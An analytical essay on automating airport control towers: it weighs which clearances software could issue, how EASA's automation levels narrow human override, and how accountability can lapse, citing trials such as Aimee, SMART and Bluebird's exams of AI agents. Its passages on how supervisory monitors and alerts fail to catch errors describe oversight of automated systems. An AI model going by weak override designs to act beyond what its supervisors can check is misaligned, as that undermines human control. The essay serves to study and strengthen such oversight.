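# Keeping Human Prudence and Accountability When an Automated Control Tower Makes Real-Time Safety Decisions

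## What a tower controller decides, and what prudence and accountability mean

Air traffic controllers work from the ground to direct aircraft in the air and on the airport surface, chiefly to prevent collisions. Croydon Airport, near London, was the first to offer this service, in 1920, from a wooden hut with windows on all four sides. In most control towers, licensed controllers still watch the runways through windows on all sides and speak to pilots by radio. They issue clearances, which permit a pilot to proceed under stated conditions, such as to take off or cross a runway. They also maintain separation, the minimum horizontal or vertical distance between aircraft.

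In all but the smallest towers, several controllers share the work. A ground controller directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways, and a local controller is responsible for the runways and the airspace within a few miles. Beyond that, radar controllers in other rooms take over.

### One departure and one arrival

Two airliners are using the same runway in daylight at an American airport, one leaving and one arriving. The departing crew receive their route clearance at the gate, then a taxi route from the ground controller. *Section 9. Departure Procedures and Separation*, part of the order that Federal Aviation Administration controllers work from, requires the taxi clearance to name the specific route. The crew and controllers have minutes for these steps, and either side can correct a mistake before it matters, unless the taxi route crosses a runway in use.

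At the runway's edge, control passes to the local controller, who can hold the aircraft short, clear it for takeoff, or tell it to "line up and wait", which puts it on the runway ready to go. The controller must tell a crew waiting there about the closest aircraft within six flying miles that is approaching the same runway. The controller may not say "behind landing traffic", because that leaves the crew to judge when the condition is met. A note in an annotated copy of *Section 9. Departure Procedures and Separation* sets a 90-second limit on how long an aircraft should wait on the runway without further instructions. The danger is that the controller will forget the aircraft. In past accidents and incidents of this kind, at least two minutes had passed since the instruction to line up and wait.

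Suppose the arriving airliner is six nautical miles from the threshold, where the landing part of the runway begins, and flying at 140 knots. It will reach the threshold in about 154 seconds. The FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control* prohibits it from crossing the threshold until the departing airliner has passed the far end of the runway, or is airborne and at least 6,000 feet from the threshold. If the departing crew need 40 seconds to line up and another 40 to get airborne and far enough away, the controller has roughly 75 seconds to spare. If the crew then spend an extra minute on a checklist, 15 seconds are left. Well before that point, the controller must choose whether to keep the departure on the ground or send the arrival around, which means telling it to abandon the landing and climb away.

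The FAA lets a controller clear an aircraft for takeoff before the required separation exists, given "reasonable assurance" that it will exist when the aircraft starts to roll. A similar rule covers landings. Both clearances therefore rely on forecasts, and the controller's skill lies largely in making them. Software already affects which clearances a controller may give. Some towers have a safety logic system, which follows surface radar and warns of conflicts on the runway. The controller may clear an arrival to land while another aircraft waits on the same runway only if this system is fully working, the cloud base is at least 800 feet, and visibility is at least two miles.

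Some decisions need hardly any judgement. A heavy aircraft leaves turbulence behind it, so the next one waits two or three minutes, or up to four if it starts from partway along the runway. With narrow exceptions, the controller has to refuse a pilot who asks to skip the wait. Other decisions must be made within seconds. Once an aircraft has begun its takeoff roll, the controller may cancel the clearance only for safety, and has perhaps half a minute before the aircraft is going too fast to stop. If an arriving aircraft has lined up with the wrong runway, the controller tells the pilot and gives a new instruction at once, or checks first if there is time. After the landing, the controller may still have to tell the pilot where to turn off and where to stop.

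Controllers give each instruction on a shared frequency, so other crews can hear it and sometimes catch a mistake. A crew must repeat back an instruction to stop short of a runway, and the controller has to ask if they do not. But ground and local controllers normally use different frequencies, so a crew about to taxi across a runway may not hear the controller clear another aircraft to land there. Colleagues in the tower provide another check. In its *Manual of Air Traffic Services* (2025), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asks controllers who work together to monitor each other's actions to guard against errors and omissions.

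### From the state to the pilot

Controllers work under rules set by several bodies. States agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, and put them into national law. A regulator turns the law into detailed rules and checks that people follow them. An air navigation service provider, public or private, employs the controllers and runs the service. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority publishes instructions for every air traffic control unit, and each unit writes a local manual that the Authority has to approve. In the United States, the FAA is both regulator and provider. American facilities can make local agreements with one another, but under the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction* those agreements may not set smaller minimum distances than the national order does, except for military traffic.

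A pilot must ordinarily obey the tower, but keeps final authority over the safety of the flight and may depart from an instruction in an emergency. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, a reprint of the FAA's manual for pilots, states that a pilot can refuse a clearance for "immediate" takeoff. The crew also decides whether to carry on or divert to another airport, according to *Controller Responsibility*, a reference page for controllers. The controller manages the spacing between aircraft and has only a limited say over what happens inside each one.

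Many of these rules are written for a human reader. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires controllers to issue a safety alert whenever an aircraft is, "in your judgment", too close to terrain, obstructions or other aircraft. If software replaces the controller, someone must decide whose judgement the rule now refers to.

### Conventional, remote and automated towers

Controllers in a conventional tower look out of the window, while those in a remote, or digital, tower work from camera and sensor images, often far from the airport. Örnsköldsvik in Sweden switched to a remote tower in 2015, with its controllers in Sundsvall. London City Airport followed in 2021, and Western Sydney Airport opened to passengers in October 2026 with its controllers in a data centre at Eastern Creek. Licensed controllers at these airports still make the same decisions as in a conventional tower, judging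 the gap between aircraft and speaking the clearance themselves.

In an automated control tower, software chooses and issues the clearances, with people supervising or absent. None seems to be in service. The Week's *How AI can — and cannot — be used to help air traffic controllers* quotes the head of Project Bluebird, a British research programme on AI in air traffic control, as saying that in every tower in the world "all decisions are made by a human". Tools on trial, such as Aimee, which Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* described at Heathrow in 2025, flag possible conflicts and leave the controller to act.

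Sales material uses "digital" for both remote and automated towers, but an approver should distinguish them. A simple test is to ask what would happen if everybody in the control room stopped talking. Clearances would stop in a remote tower but continue in an automated one. A good record for remote towers is evidence about cameras, data links and screens, so it gives an approver almost no evidence about whether software chooses clearances well.

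### Prudence

Prudence once meant more than the caution it suggests in everyday English, and the older meaning fits a control tower better. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to deliberate well about what to do. It deals with particular cases and so comes with experience, which is why, he observed, young people can be good at geometry but are hardly ever practically wise. He also explained that rules cannot cover every case, because laws have to be general and some cases will arise that the lawmaker did not foresee. A good judge then decides as the lawmaker would have if present.

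Thomas Aquinas, who built on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, divided prudence into three acts: taking counsel, judging, and commanding. He held that commanding was the chief act. On his account, a controller who sees a conflict and works out the right answer but does not speak has failed in prudence. The qualities he listed as parts of prudence include memory, willingness to learn from others, quickness in the face of the unexpected, foresight, and attention to circumstances, all of which would fit in a controller's training syllabus.

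The common law also judges conduct against that of a prudent person. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an English judge defined negligence partly as doing what "a prudent and reasonable man would not do". People with special skills are compared with an ordinarily competent member of their profession. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality, under which a person is negligent if they omit a precaution when B < P × L. B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If sending an arriving aircraft around costs $10,000 in fuel and delay, and a runway collision would cost $1 billion, the controller should take the precaution when the chance of collision is above one in 100,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out the risk of the go-around itself. Nobody in a tower does this calculation,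 but it shows why a careful controller gives up a landing that would almost certainly have gone well.

Aristotle would not have called software prudent, because he kept that word for people who aim at good ends and used "cleverness" for skill at reaching any end. An approver does not need to settle whether a machine can have ends of its own, because reasonable care is a standard for conduct more than for character. Prudence can then mean using judgement to notice when a rule or plan does not fit the case, allow for what is unknown, and act in time, all of which leave evidence an observer can see.

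One is noticing unusual events and interpreting them correctly. The FAA forbids controllers to withhold a landing clearance indefinitely from a pilot who seems to be breaking the regulations, because the apparent violation may be the result of an emergency. A controller who sees an aircraft in danger also must not assume that whoever is responsible for it has noticed the danger.

Keeping a margin is less visible, because when it works nothing happens. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and one controller plans to turn one of them in thirty seconds. If the radio works and nobody interrupts, the aircraft will never come too close. A controller who is ensuring separation turns it now, so that the instructions already given stay safe even if conditions vary and no further instruction is given. Neither controller would have a separation loss on record, so counting losses can't show which of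 them kept a margin.

Most people think of prudence first as departing from procedure for a reason, but the rules allow less of this than one might expect. American controllers must follow the order's procedures except in listed circumstances, such as helping an aircraft that has declared an emergency, and the FAA asks them to use their "best judgment" in situations the order does not cover. The Civil Aviation Authority lets British controllers use their "own discretion and initiative" in unusual circumstances, a provision also meant for gaps in the procedures. But they may deviate from basic procedures just to speed up traffic only when "quite sure" that they can do the extra coordination without overload or any loss of safety. Controllers therefore have the most freedom when the procedures do not cover a situation or an aircraft is in trouble, and a machine that often improved on the procedures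 in routine traffic would not be showing prudence.

A controller can also refuse a request, using the standard word "unable" and giving a reason if time permits. There are degrees of refusal. *Conditional Phrases*, a piece of US Navy controller training, describes a pilot who keeps asking to land on a closed runway. The controller quotes the closure notice and explains that no clearance is possible. If the pilot still insists, and landing would not endanger other traffic, the controller says that the landing will be at the pilot's own risk. A system that refused every doubtful request would also fail, because aircraft cannot stay in the air indefinitely and each go-around puts a low, climbing aeroplane back among the others.

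### The aircraft that cannot confirm its landing gear

Amy Pritchett, a professor of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argues that AI can perform only the functions its designers planned for. Her example, as summarised by The Week, is an aircraft whose cockpit indicators cannot confirm that its landing gear is extended. The aircraft has to fly low past the tower so that somebody can look at the gear, which AI cannot do.

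A controller would handle it roughly as follows. The pilot reports the fault, and the controller asks what special handling the crew want. If they want a low pass, the controller moves other traffic out of the way, watches the aircraft go by and reports what is visible. The crew decide what to do next. If doubt remains, the controller alerts the rescue crews and passes the details to anyone else who will handle the flight.

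The pass provides quite limited information. SKYbrary's *Landing Gear Problems*, guidance for flight crews from an aviation safety reference site, points out that the main question is usually whether the gear is locked down, which nobody on the ground can reliably see. Many airlines' manuals forbid the manoeuvre or attach strong caveats to it. The companion guidance for controllers, also called *Landing Gear Problems*, warns that they should say the gear "appears down" rather than certify that it is down and locked.

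The example is weak proof of what machines cannot do. The Navy teaches the low pass, and the British *Radiotelephony Manual* includes set phrases for reporting the result, down to which wheel appears up, so a designer could plan for it too. Image recognition can tell an extended wheel from a retracted one, and Aimee's developers say their system can learn to check whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. Pritchett's broader premise fits traditional software better than it fits current general-purpose AI models, which interpret pictures and respond to requests that no designer listed.

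Her premise may still come true for another reason. A regulator approves an automated system for an operating envelope, the stated conditions of traffic, weather and equipment within which it may work. If the approval covers only listed functions, an unlisted request has to go to a person, however capable the software is. The controller also has harder work than looking at the gear. An aircraft whose gear collapses may block the runway for hours, so before the landing is attempted, the controller has to think about the four aircraft behind it, which of them is short of fuel, and whether to send some elsewhere. The controller also has to say that the gear "appears" down, and mean that qualification. An unqualified "your gear is down" from a machine with excellent cameras would be worse than a cautious report from a person using binoculars.

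### Accountability

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens thought the word had come to stand for good government in general, and he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did. The forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may then face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements may still be valuable, but it is not accountability.

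A controller's forums are the employer, the regulator that issued the licence, an accident investigator and possibly a court. The consequences range from retraining to loss of the licence or worse. The forum that asks the questions need not be the one that imposes them. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who usually cannot enforce anything and leave that to parliament, and an accident investigator is in much the same position. Consequences do not have to follow every time, but they must be possible for the controller to be held to account rather than merely provide information.

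To address accountability, a supplier is likely to offer transparency first. An automated tower can store every sensor reading and every option the software rejected, which is far more than anyone can extract from a controller's memory. Bovens treats such openness as only a precondition of accountability, because it does not oblige a particular actor to answer to a particular forum. The software cannot be that actor, even if it produces fluent explanations, because only the provider and the supplier would feel the consequences of withdrawing it from service. Bovens's actor can be an organisation as well as an individual, so an automated tower can still be accountable, but somebody has to name the actor beforehand.

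Prudence and accountability can each exist without the other. An automated tower might work for ten years with better judgement than the people it replaced, then clear an aircraft onto an occupied runway. The provider could explain that it used the software as instructed, the supplier could show that the software met its specification, and the regulator could show that the evidence for approval was sound. All three might be telling the truth, yet nobody would be obliged to answer for the clearance. The victims' families would have no one to question, and no one would be under pressure to change anything.

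The opposite failure is to hold someone accountable who had no power to prevent the accident. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported that the controllers had warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft, but could not prevent the collision. Those controllers were handling the traffic themselves. A supervisor who watches an automated controller, and may intervene but does not make each decision, would have to use part of those 20 seconds to work out what the software was doing. If the rules name that supervisor as the responsible person, they satisfy Bovens's definition by providing an actor, a forum, an explanation and a penalty, even though the supervisor could not have changed the outcome. The definition does not require that the actor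 had the power to act otherwise, so anyone approving an automated tower has to add that requirement.

Anyone who approves such a tower therefore has to answer two questions, and good evidence on one does not help answer the other. The first is whether the software, staff and procedures together notice unusual cases, keep a safety margin, and depart from the plan or refuse a request when there is reason to, all within the seconds available. The second is which identified person or body has to explain each clearance, to whom and with what possible consequences, and whether that person or body had a real chance to change the decision.

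## Deciding which functions to hand over

A proposal to automate a tower will usually cover only some of the controllers' work, so an approver has to establish exactly which parts software would do. Job titles are too coarse for this because a single task can involve several steps. For example, a local controller fitting a departure in ahead of an arrival has to watch, forecast, choose and speak. Software could take over any one of these steps, and the risks would be quite different for each.

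### Four stages of a decision

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a widely used way to divide work between people and machines. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. In a tower, a camera might detect an aircraft on the runway, and a forecast might show that it will still be there when the next one arrives. A controller or the system then chooses a go-around, and a radio call orders it.

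Automation at each stage can range from none to complete. For the choosing stage, the three researchers used a ten-step scale. At step one the computer gives no help. At step four it suggests one option, and at step five it carries out that option if the person approves. At step six the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out, and at step ten the computer acts without regard to the person. For a tower, the difference between steps five and six matters most, because a step-six system will issue a clearance even if a busy controller does nothing, whereas a step-five system will not.

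Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to ask first how automation would affect a person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable it would be and how much harm its errors would do. They were readier to recommend heavy automation for gathering and analysing information than for making choices where an error would do serious harm. Towers have developed in roughly that order. By September 2026 the FAA had installed a surface surveillance tool at 100 of the 220 American airports due to receive it, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). The tool shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are, even in bad weather, but controllers interpret the picture themselves. The safety logic system in some towers also analyses the picture.

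### Where the human override ends

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the same four stages to classify AI systems, but added authority, the ability to make decisions without anyone else's approval. EASA published the latest final version in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. In June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03, which it said would extend the guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026), and comments closed in August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the draft's opening chapters, the draft adds a Level 0 and keeps the other sub-levels.

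The table below paraphrases Issue 02, except for Level 0, which follows *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper the agency wrote for a regulators' conference in September.

| Level | What the software does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Makes every decision, without dealing with the software directly |
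| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the person gather and analyse information | Makes every decision |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the person choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Can check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them fairly independently | Can intervene in every action, but has only partial authority |
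| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts | Can override selected decisions when an alert calls for it |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Cannot override |

The override disappears at Level 3B, but it is already much weaker at Level 3A, where it depends on an alert. If the software that chose the clearance also issues the alert, an error it cannot detect will produce no alert. The draft of Issue 03 also provides for an independent system to do the monitoring in place of a person, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. That may help with undetected errors, provided the second system does not miss the same ones. EASA considers the human user accountable for operations up to Level 2 and acknowledges that accountability at Level 3 will need separate consideration.

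EASA rates a system by the highest level it can reach, even when it is operating at a lower one. A tower system that works at Level 3A only between midnight and five in the morning has a Level 3A rating all day, and a supplier cannot lower the rating by promising that Level 3A will rarely be used. But Issue 02 rates only systems that contain machine learning. Conventional software, in which programmers wrote every rule, could issue takeoff clearances without having an AI level. It would still need approval as air traffic equipment, but an approver who looked only for an AI level would miss the most important fact about it, which is that it issues clearances.

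The levels describe what a design permits, but not how long a supervisor has to intervene. An airliner taxiing at 15 knots covers nearly 80 metres in ten seconds, enough to take it past the holding line and onto the runway. If software wrongly clears it to cross, a supervisor at Level 2B has the authority to stop it but may have only those ten seconds to notice the error, understand it and warn the crew. For that decision, Level 2B may differ little in practice from Level 3B.

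### The functions of a small airport tower

The ratings below are for an imagined airport with one runway, a taxiway that crosses it, a few airline flights and a flying school. They are illustrative, and an approver would need local records to replace them. "Exceptions" are cases outside the usual pattern, such as a vehicle in the way or a pilot who misunderstands.

| Function | Time to choose | Reversible? | Exceptions | Harm from a wrong answer | Who should choose |
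|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting weather and runway information | Minutes | Yes, with a new broadcast | Rare | Moderate | Software |
| Route clearance at the gate | Minutes | Yes, until takeoff | Uncommon | Moderate | Software |
| Pushback and engine start | A minute or more | Mostly, since the aircraft can stop | Uncommon | Low to moderate | Software, within set limits |
| Taxi route that stays off the runway | Up to a minute | Mostly, since the aircraft can stop | Common | Moderate | Controller, from a software proposal |
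| Crossing the runway | Seconds | Only before the holding line | Uncommon | Catastrophic | Controller, with a software block |
| Takeoff clearance | Seconds | Briefly, and at some risk | Uncommon | Catastrophic | Controller, with a software block |
| Landing clearance | Seconds to a minute | Yes, by a go-around | Uncommon | Catastrophic | Controller, with a software block |
| Ordering a go-around | Seconds | No, but usually safe | Uncommon | Low if needless, catastrophic if omitted | Controller, with a software warning |
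| Sequencing training aircraft | Tens of seconds | Usually | Constant | Catastrophic | Controller |
| Emergencies and unlisted requests | Varies | Often not | Every case | Catastrophic | Controller |

Route clearance is a good candidate for handing over because the flight plan already contains most of the clearance and there is time to correct a mistake. A wrong altitude or departure route could still cause a conflict in the air, so the software should pass any mismatch to a person. Pushback is also suitable, because the aircraft moves at walking pace and the ground crew can see what is behind it.

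Taxiing looks similar but has far more exceptions. A fuel truck may stop in the wrong place, a contractor may close a taxiway an hour early, or a student pilot may take a wrong turn. In *One of the world's busiest airports is piloting using AI*, Colin Rigby of Keele University told Min he expected that developers had trained such systems mostly on routine operations, whereas controllers most need help when operations are not routine. Developers can simulate unusual cases, but only those they think of or find in records, so a function with many exceptions needs a controller who has followed the traffic from the start.

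Exceptions are a problem even when they are uncommon. Suppose the airport has 100 takeoffs and landings a day, and one in 200 does not fit the usual pattern. That is one exception every two days, or about 180 a year. If software handled the rest, most shifts would pass without an exception, but somebody would still have to be ready to respond to one within seconds.

The more harm an error can do, the rarer it has to be. If software made one serious error in every 100,000 clearances, it would wrongly clear a pushback at this airport every five or six years, assuming 50 pushbacks a day. The likely result is a damaged wingtip. The same error rate for takeoff clearances would put an aircraft on a runway it should not be using just as often. A crew looking out of the window would catch some of these errors, but in fog they might see nothing until it was too late.

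Software can still be useful in the runway functions because an error in one direction does much more harm than an error in the other. Wrongly refusing a takeoff makes the aircraft wait, while wrongly granting one may kill people. An approver could therefore let software block a runway clearance but allow only the controller to grant one. For the same reason, ordering a go-around is the runway decision closest to being suitable for full automation, though a needless go-around carries some risk.

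Dividing the work between software and people also creates a new task, which is handing aircraft from one to the other. If software runs the taxiways and a controller runs the runway, the software determines how fast aircraft reach the holding line, and the controller has to handle them as they arrive. Controllers already manage such handovers among themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses air traffic control as an example, makes each controller responsible for the traffic in their own sector and for handing aircraft over safely to the next. A plan for an automated tower should specify who performs the handover between software and controller, and what happens if the controller is not ready to accept an aircraft. EASA's rule that a task may belong to the user or to the system, but not to both at once, is a sensible check on the plan.

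### What existing systems do

Searidge Technologies develops Aimee, the AI platform on trial at Heathrow. Aimee uses cameras at the runway exits to recognise when every part of an aircraft has left the runway. It is meant for days when controllers have a poor view from the tower and Heathrow can land fewer aircraft. Marco Rueckert, a Searidge executive, said it could give Heathrow an extra 20% of landing capacity on such days (Rueckert, in *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers*). By late 2024 the system had processed more than 40,000 flights in tests, and Singapore was looking into similar technology, as Min reported. NATS, Britain's main air navigation service provider, was preparing a digital backup tower for Heathrow by 2027.

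Aimee's role at Heathrow would be Level 1A, because it supplies information and the controller still decides. That rating understates how much could depend on Aimee. When controllers cannot see the exit for themselves, a mistaken "runway vacated" could lead them directly to clear the next aircraft to land, because they would have little time to check it.

NATS and Searidge have also used Aimee to test spoken clearances. In a trial NATS described in 2022, the software processed recordings of pilots' real radio requests for departure clearance. The intended system would interpret the request, check it against the flight data, and reply by radio. If it did not recognise the request, it would ask the crew to repeat it, and after a second failure it would tell them to contact the tower. The trial took place outside live operations and did not cover engine start, pushback, taxiing or takeoff. The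 intended system would be Level 2A if a controller directed it and checked each exchange, but a higher level if nobody was listening.

Aimee correctly interpreted 83% of the requests, against an initial target of about 75%. It interpreted 91% of standard requests correctly and 86% of those where the pilot left something out, so its accuracy on the remaining requests must have been below 83%. At an airport with 50 departures a day, that overall rate would leave eight or nine requests a day not correctly interpreted at the first attempt. Asking the pilot again works well if the software detects its failure, but the published percentages do not separate those cases from requests it misread without detecting the error. An approver would need that breakdown before handing over even a function that tolerates errors relatively well.

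ARGOS is a more ambitious prototype, but it is designed for high-altitude traffic rather than for towers. Eurocontrol, a European air traffic management organisation, is developing it at its Maastricht centre, which handles such traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. The software is meant to work out conflict-free instructions and eventually send some of them to aircraft by data link. That would put it at Level 2 or 3A, depending on how closely controllers supervised it. Controllers usually have minutes to resolve a conflict between aircraft cruising at high altitude, so success at Maastricht would be weak evidence that such software could handle a runway conflict, where the controller has seconds.

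The American SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) tool plans traffic flow and does not separate aircraft. The FAA began limited use of it around Washington on 21 September 2026, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. FAA staff must review its recommendations, so it would be Level 1B on EASA's scale. The launch covers the region's three main airports, according to *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports* (Zawodny, 2026). However, the FAA had planned to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. That is far above any airspace a tower controls.

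The FAA is buying SMART to improve efficiency. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, complained in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities has a unified national picture. The FAA's $875 million, 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence covers SMART and the flow-management system around it, according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

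US transportation secretary Sean Duffy made the distinction sound less clear in April 2026, when he described a controller receiving a notice to alter one aircraft's path up to two hours before a conflict (Travel Tomorrow, 2026). That resembles separation, but a forecast made that far ahead cannot guarantee it. At 480 knots, an airliner running one minute late is eight nautical miles from its predicted position, while radar controllers at high altitude commonly keep aircraft five miles apart. SMART can reduce the number of conflicts that reach a controller. But the FAA also expects it to create capacity for new airlines and other aircraft, so controllers may have more traffic to sort out when the forecast is wrong.

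As of December 2026, no tower seems to let software choose and issue takeoff, landing or runway-crossing clearances in live service. Some airports do deliver route clearances automatically, as text over a data link, and NATS intended its trial of spoken clearances for aircraft without a working link. Automating route clearances fits the function table fairly well, since aircraft receive them at the gate, where a mistake is easiest to correct.

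### Assisting and replacing

Ministers and vendors promise that AI will assist controllers, not replace them. Transportation Secretary Duffy told CBS News "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace a controller and manage the airspace (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). In September he promised "a slow roll into the airspace", with AI providing information to controllers (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). But he also told CBS News that controllers need more tools because human beings make mistakes. A later secretary could use the same reason to let the tools decide, once their error rate looked lower than the controllers'.

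Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was sceptical about bringing SMART to the Washington airports. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. SMART is a planning tool and does not issue clearances, so an approver should not treat Beyer's softer tone as support for an automated tower that would.

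Vendors tend to make the same promise as Duffy while also advertising savings. Rueckert wrote that AI "doesn't replace human controllers", but the same article listed lower operating costs from better use of resources as a benefit. Those savings need not come from staffing, but controllers are expensive to employ. NATS hoped the spoken-clearance work might one day automate some of controllers' routine tasks. Automating those tasks is consistent with assisting controllers until an employer needs fewer of them.

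The European master plan for modernising air traffic management has not settled the matter either. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Marc Baumgartner found the controller's future role ambiguous from the plan's first edition in 2012 to the 2025 edition. In some concepts the controller disappears or becomes a system manager, and in others the controller remains an essential member of a team with the software. Baumgartner represents the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) in the research programme behind the plan, and so has an interest in the answer. But the complaint is fair, because "assisting" has no fixed meaning until somebody decides what the controller's job will be.

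Baumgartner rejected the idea that controllers oppose all change, and attributed their doubts partly to decades of tools that seldom worked as promised. The industry's bigger omission, in Baumgartner's view, is its failure to address liability. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, has generally supported new equipment on condition that working controllers help design and test it. That condition improves the equipment but does not limit how much of the controllers' job it may eventually do.

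### Working with too few controllers

The FAA employs around 11,000 controllers against a target of 12,563, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*. The previous target was 14,633. Lowering it cut the shortfall from about 3,600 to about 1,600 without adding any controllers. The FAA could cite a tool that appears to save work as a reason to lower the target again.

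A staff shortage can turn assistance into replacement without anyone deciding to make that change. Suppose two controllers each make 30 decisions an hour, or one every two minutes. If each decision includes a 20-second radio exchange, 100 seconds remain for looking, thinking and checking. The tower then acquires software that proposes each clearance, and when one controller leaves, the manager does not fill the post. The remaining controller makes 60 decisions an hour and has 40 seconds for each after the radio exchange. If traffic later grows by half, only 20 seconds remain. The controller still approves every clearance, so the system is still at Level 1B, but the easiest way to keep up is to accept whatever the software proposes.

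By then it would be hard for the tower to go back. Airlines would have built schedules around the extra capacity, so switching the software off would cause delays the same afternoon. Training a replacement for the missing controller would take years, and a recruit who had trained alongside the software might have little practice working without it. A manager under that pressure could reasonably ask why the controller has to press a button he or she almost always presses. Moving from step five to step six of the ten-step scale, so that clearances go out unless the controller objects, would look like a small change to the screen.

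Short staffing is a serious argument for handing over more functions. An understaffed tower already runs risks, and the alternative to software may be one tired controller doing two jobs. Refusing the software would then protect a standard of human judgement that the tower no longer meets. An approver should compare the automated tower with the staffing the airport will actually have. That comparison may well favour software that monitors the runway and warns of conflicts, since it adds a check without removing one. But it would not by itself justify letting the software clear aircraft, or leaving a post empty because the software gives warnings.

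Some systems are also easier than others to turn into controllers. SMART has no means of speaking to a pilot, and the FAA would have to build and approve something quite different to make it a tower controller. Aimee is closer to that role. Its developers have trained it to recognise when a runway is clear and tested it on radio conversations with pilots, so the main thing it lacks for issuing landing clearances is the ability to decide when to give one. Nothing suggests that Searidge or NATS plans to add that ability, but a later owner could do so despite the promise to assist controllers.

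"Assist, not replace" is therefore a poor boundary for a short-staffed tower unless the approval turns it into conditions that somebody can check. For example, the approval could require the tower to have enough controllers to handle its scheduled traffic with the software switched off, and could state that a controller's silence never counts as consent to a runway clearance. Both conditions cost money, and the staffing condition would remove much of the saving a short-staffed provider hoped for. A provider that cannot accept them is proposing to replace controllers, and the approver should judge the proposal as Level 2B or higher, even if the provider describes the software as assistance.

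## Testing whether the machine acts prudently

When software chooses clearances, an examiner has to look at each clearance as the software issues it and ask whether the aircraft would still have been safe if the pilot had responded slowly, the wind had changed or the radio had failed. This check is needed even if the provider's trials ran for a year without a loss of separation, because a count of losses cannot show whether the software kept a safety margin.

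Training colleges already examine student controllers in simulated exercises. An instructor watches and marks how the student handled the traffic as well as whether the aircraft stayed apart. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has given software the same exams.

### A trainee's exam for software

Bluebird's researchers adapted their scheme, Machine Basic Training, from Area Basic, a five-month course that NATS gives to all new trainees (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Area controllers use radar screens to direct aircraft en route between airports, and do not work in a tower. Students practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, while someone else plays the pilots. British regulation sets what the course must teach, and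 NATS has turned the practical part into 39 objectives, such as "Identify separation problems".

The course grades students on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Coordination means keeping to agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and at what height an aircraft will cross the boundary. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers decided not to test software on communication or human factors.

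Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but they cannot see the exam exercises. The exam is three 30-minute simulated sessions. An instructor watches each session, grades every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor will usually forgive a small, isolated slip but not a repeated flaw in technique, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

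An exam like this is useful only if instructors agree with one another. To check, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software. The average correlation between instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64, but it follows almost directly from the average correlation and so adds little evidence. The instructors agreed far more than chance would produce, and they graded software as consistently as trainees. But with a correlation of 0.59, one instructor could easily mark down a run that another would accept, so an approver should not rely on a single examiner.

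Two prototypes took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. It deals with conflicts between aircraft first, then tries to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising levels. Falcon is an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts planned flight paths, searching for the most efficient set that meets its safety requirements. The table shows the assessors' final decisions, where "pass" means a satisfactory grade.

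| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
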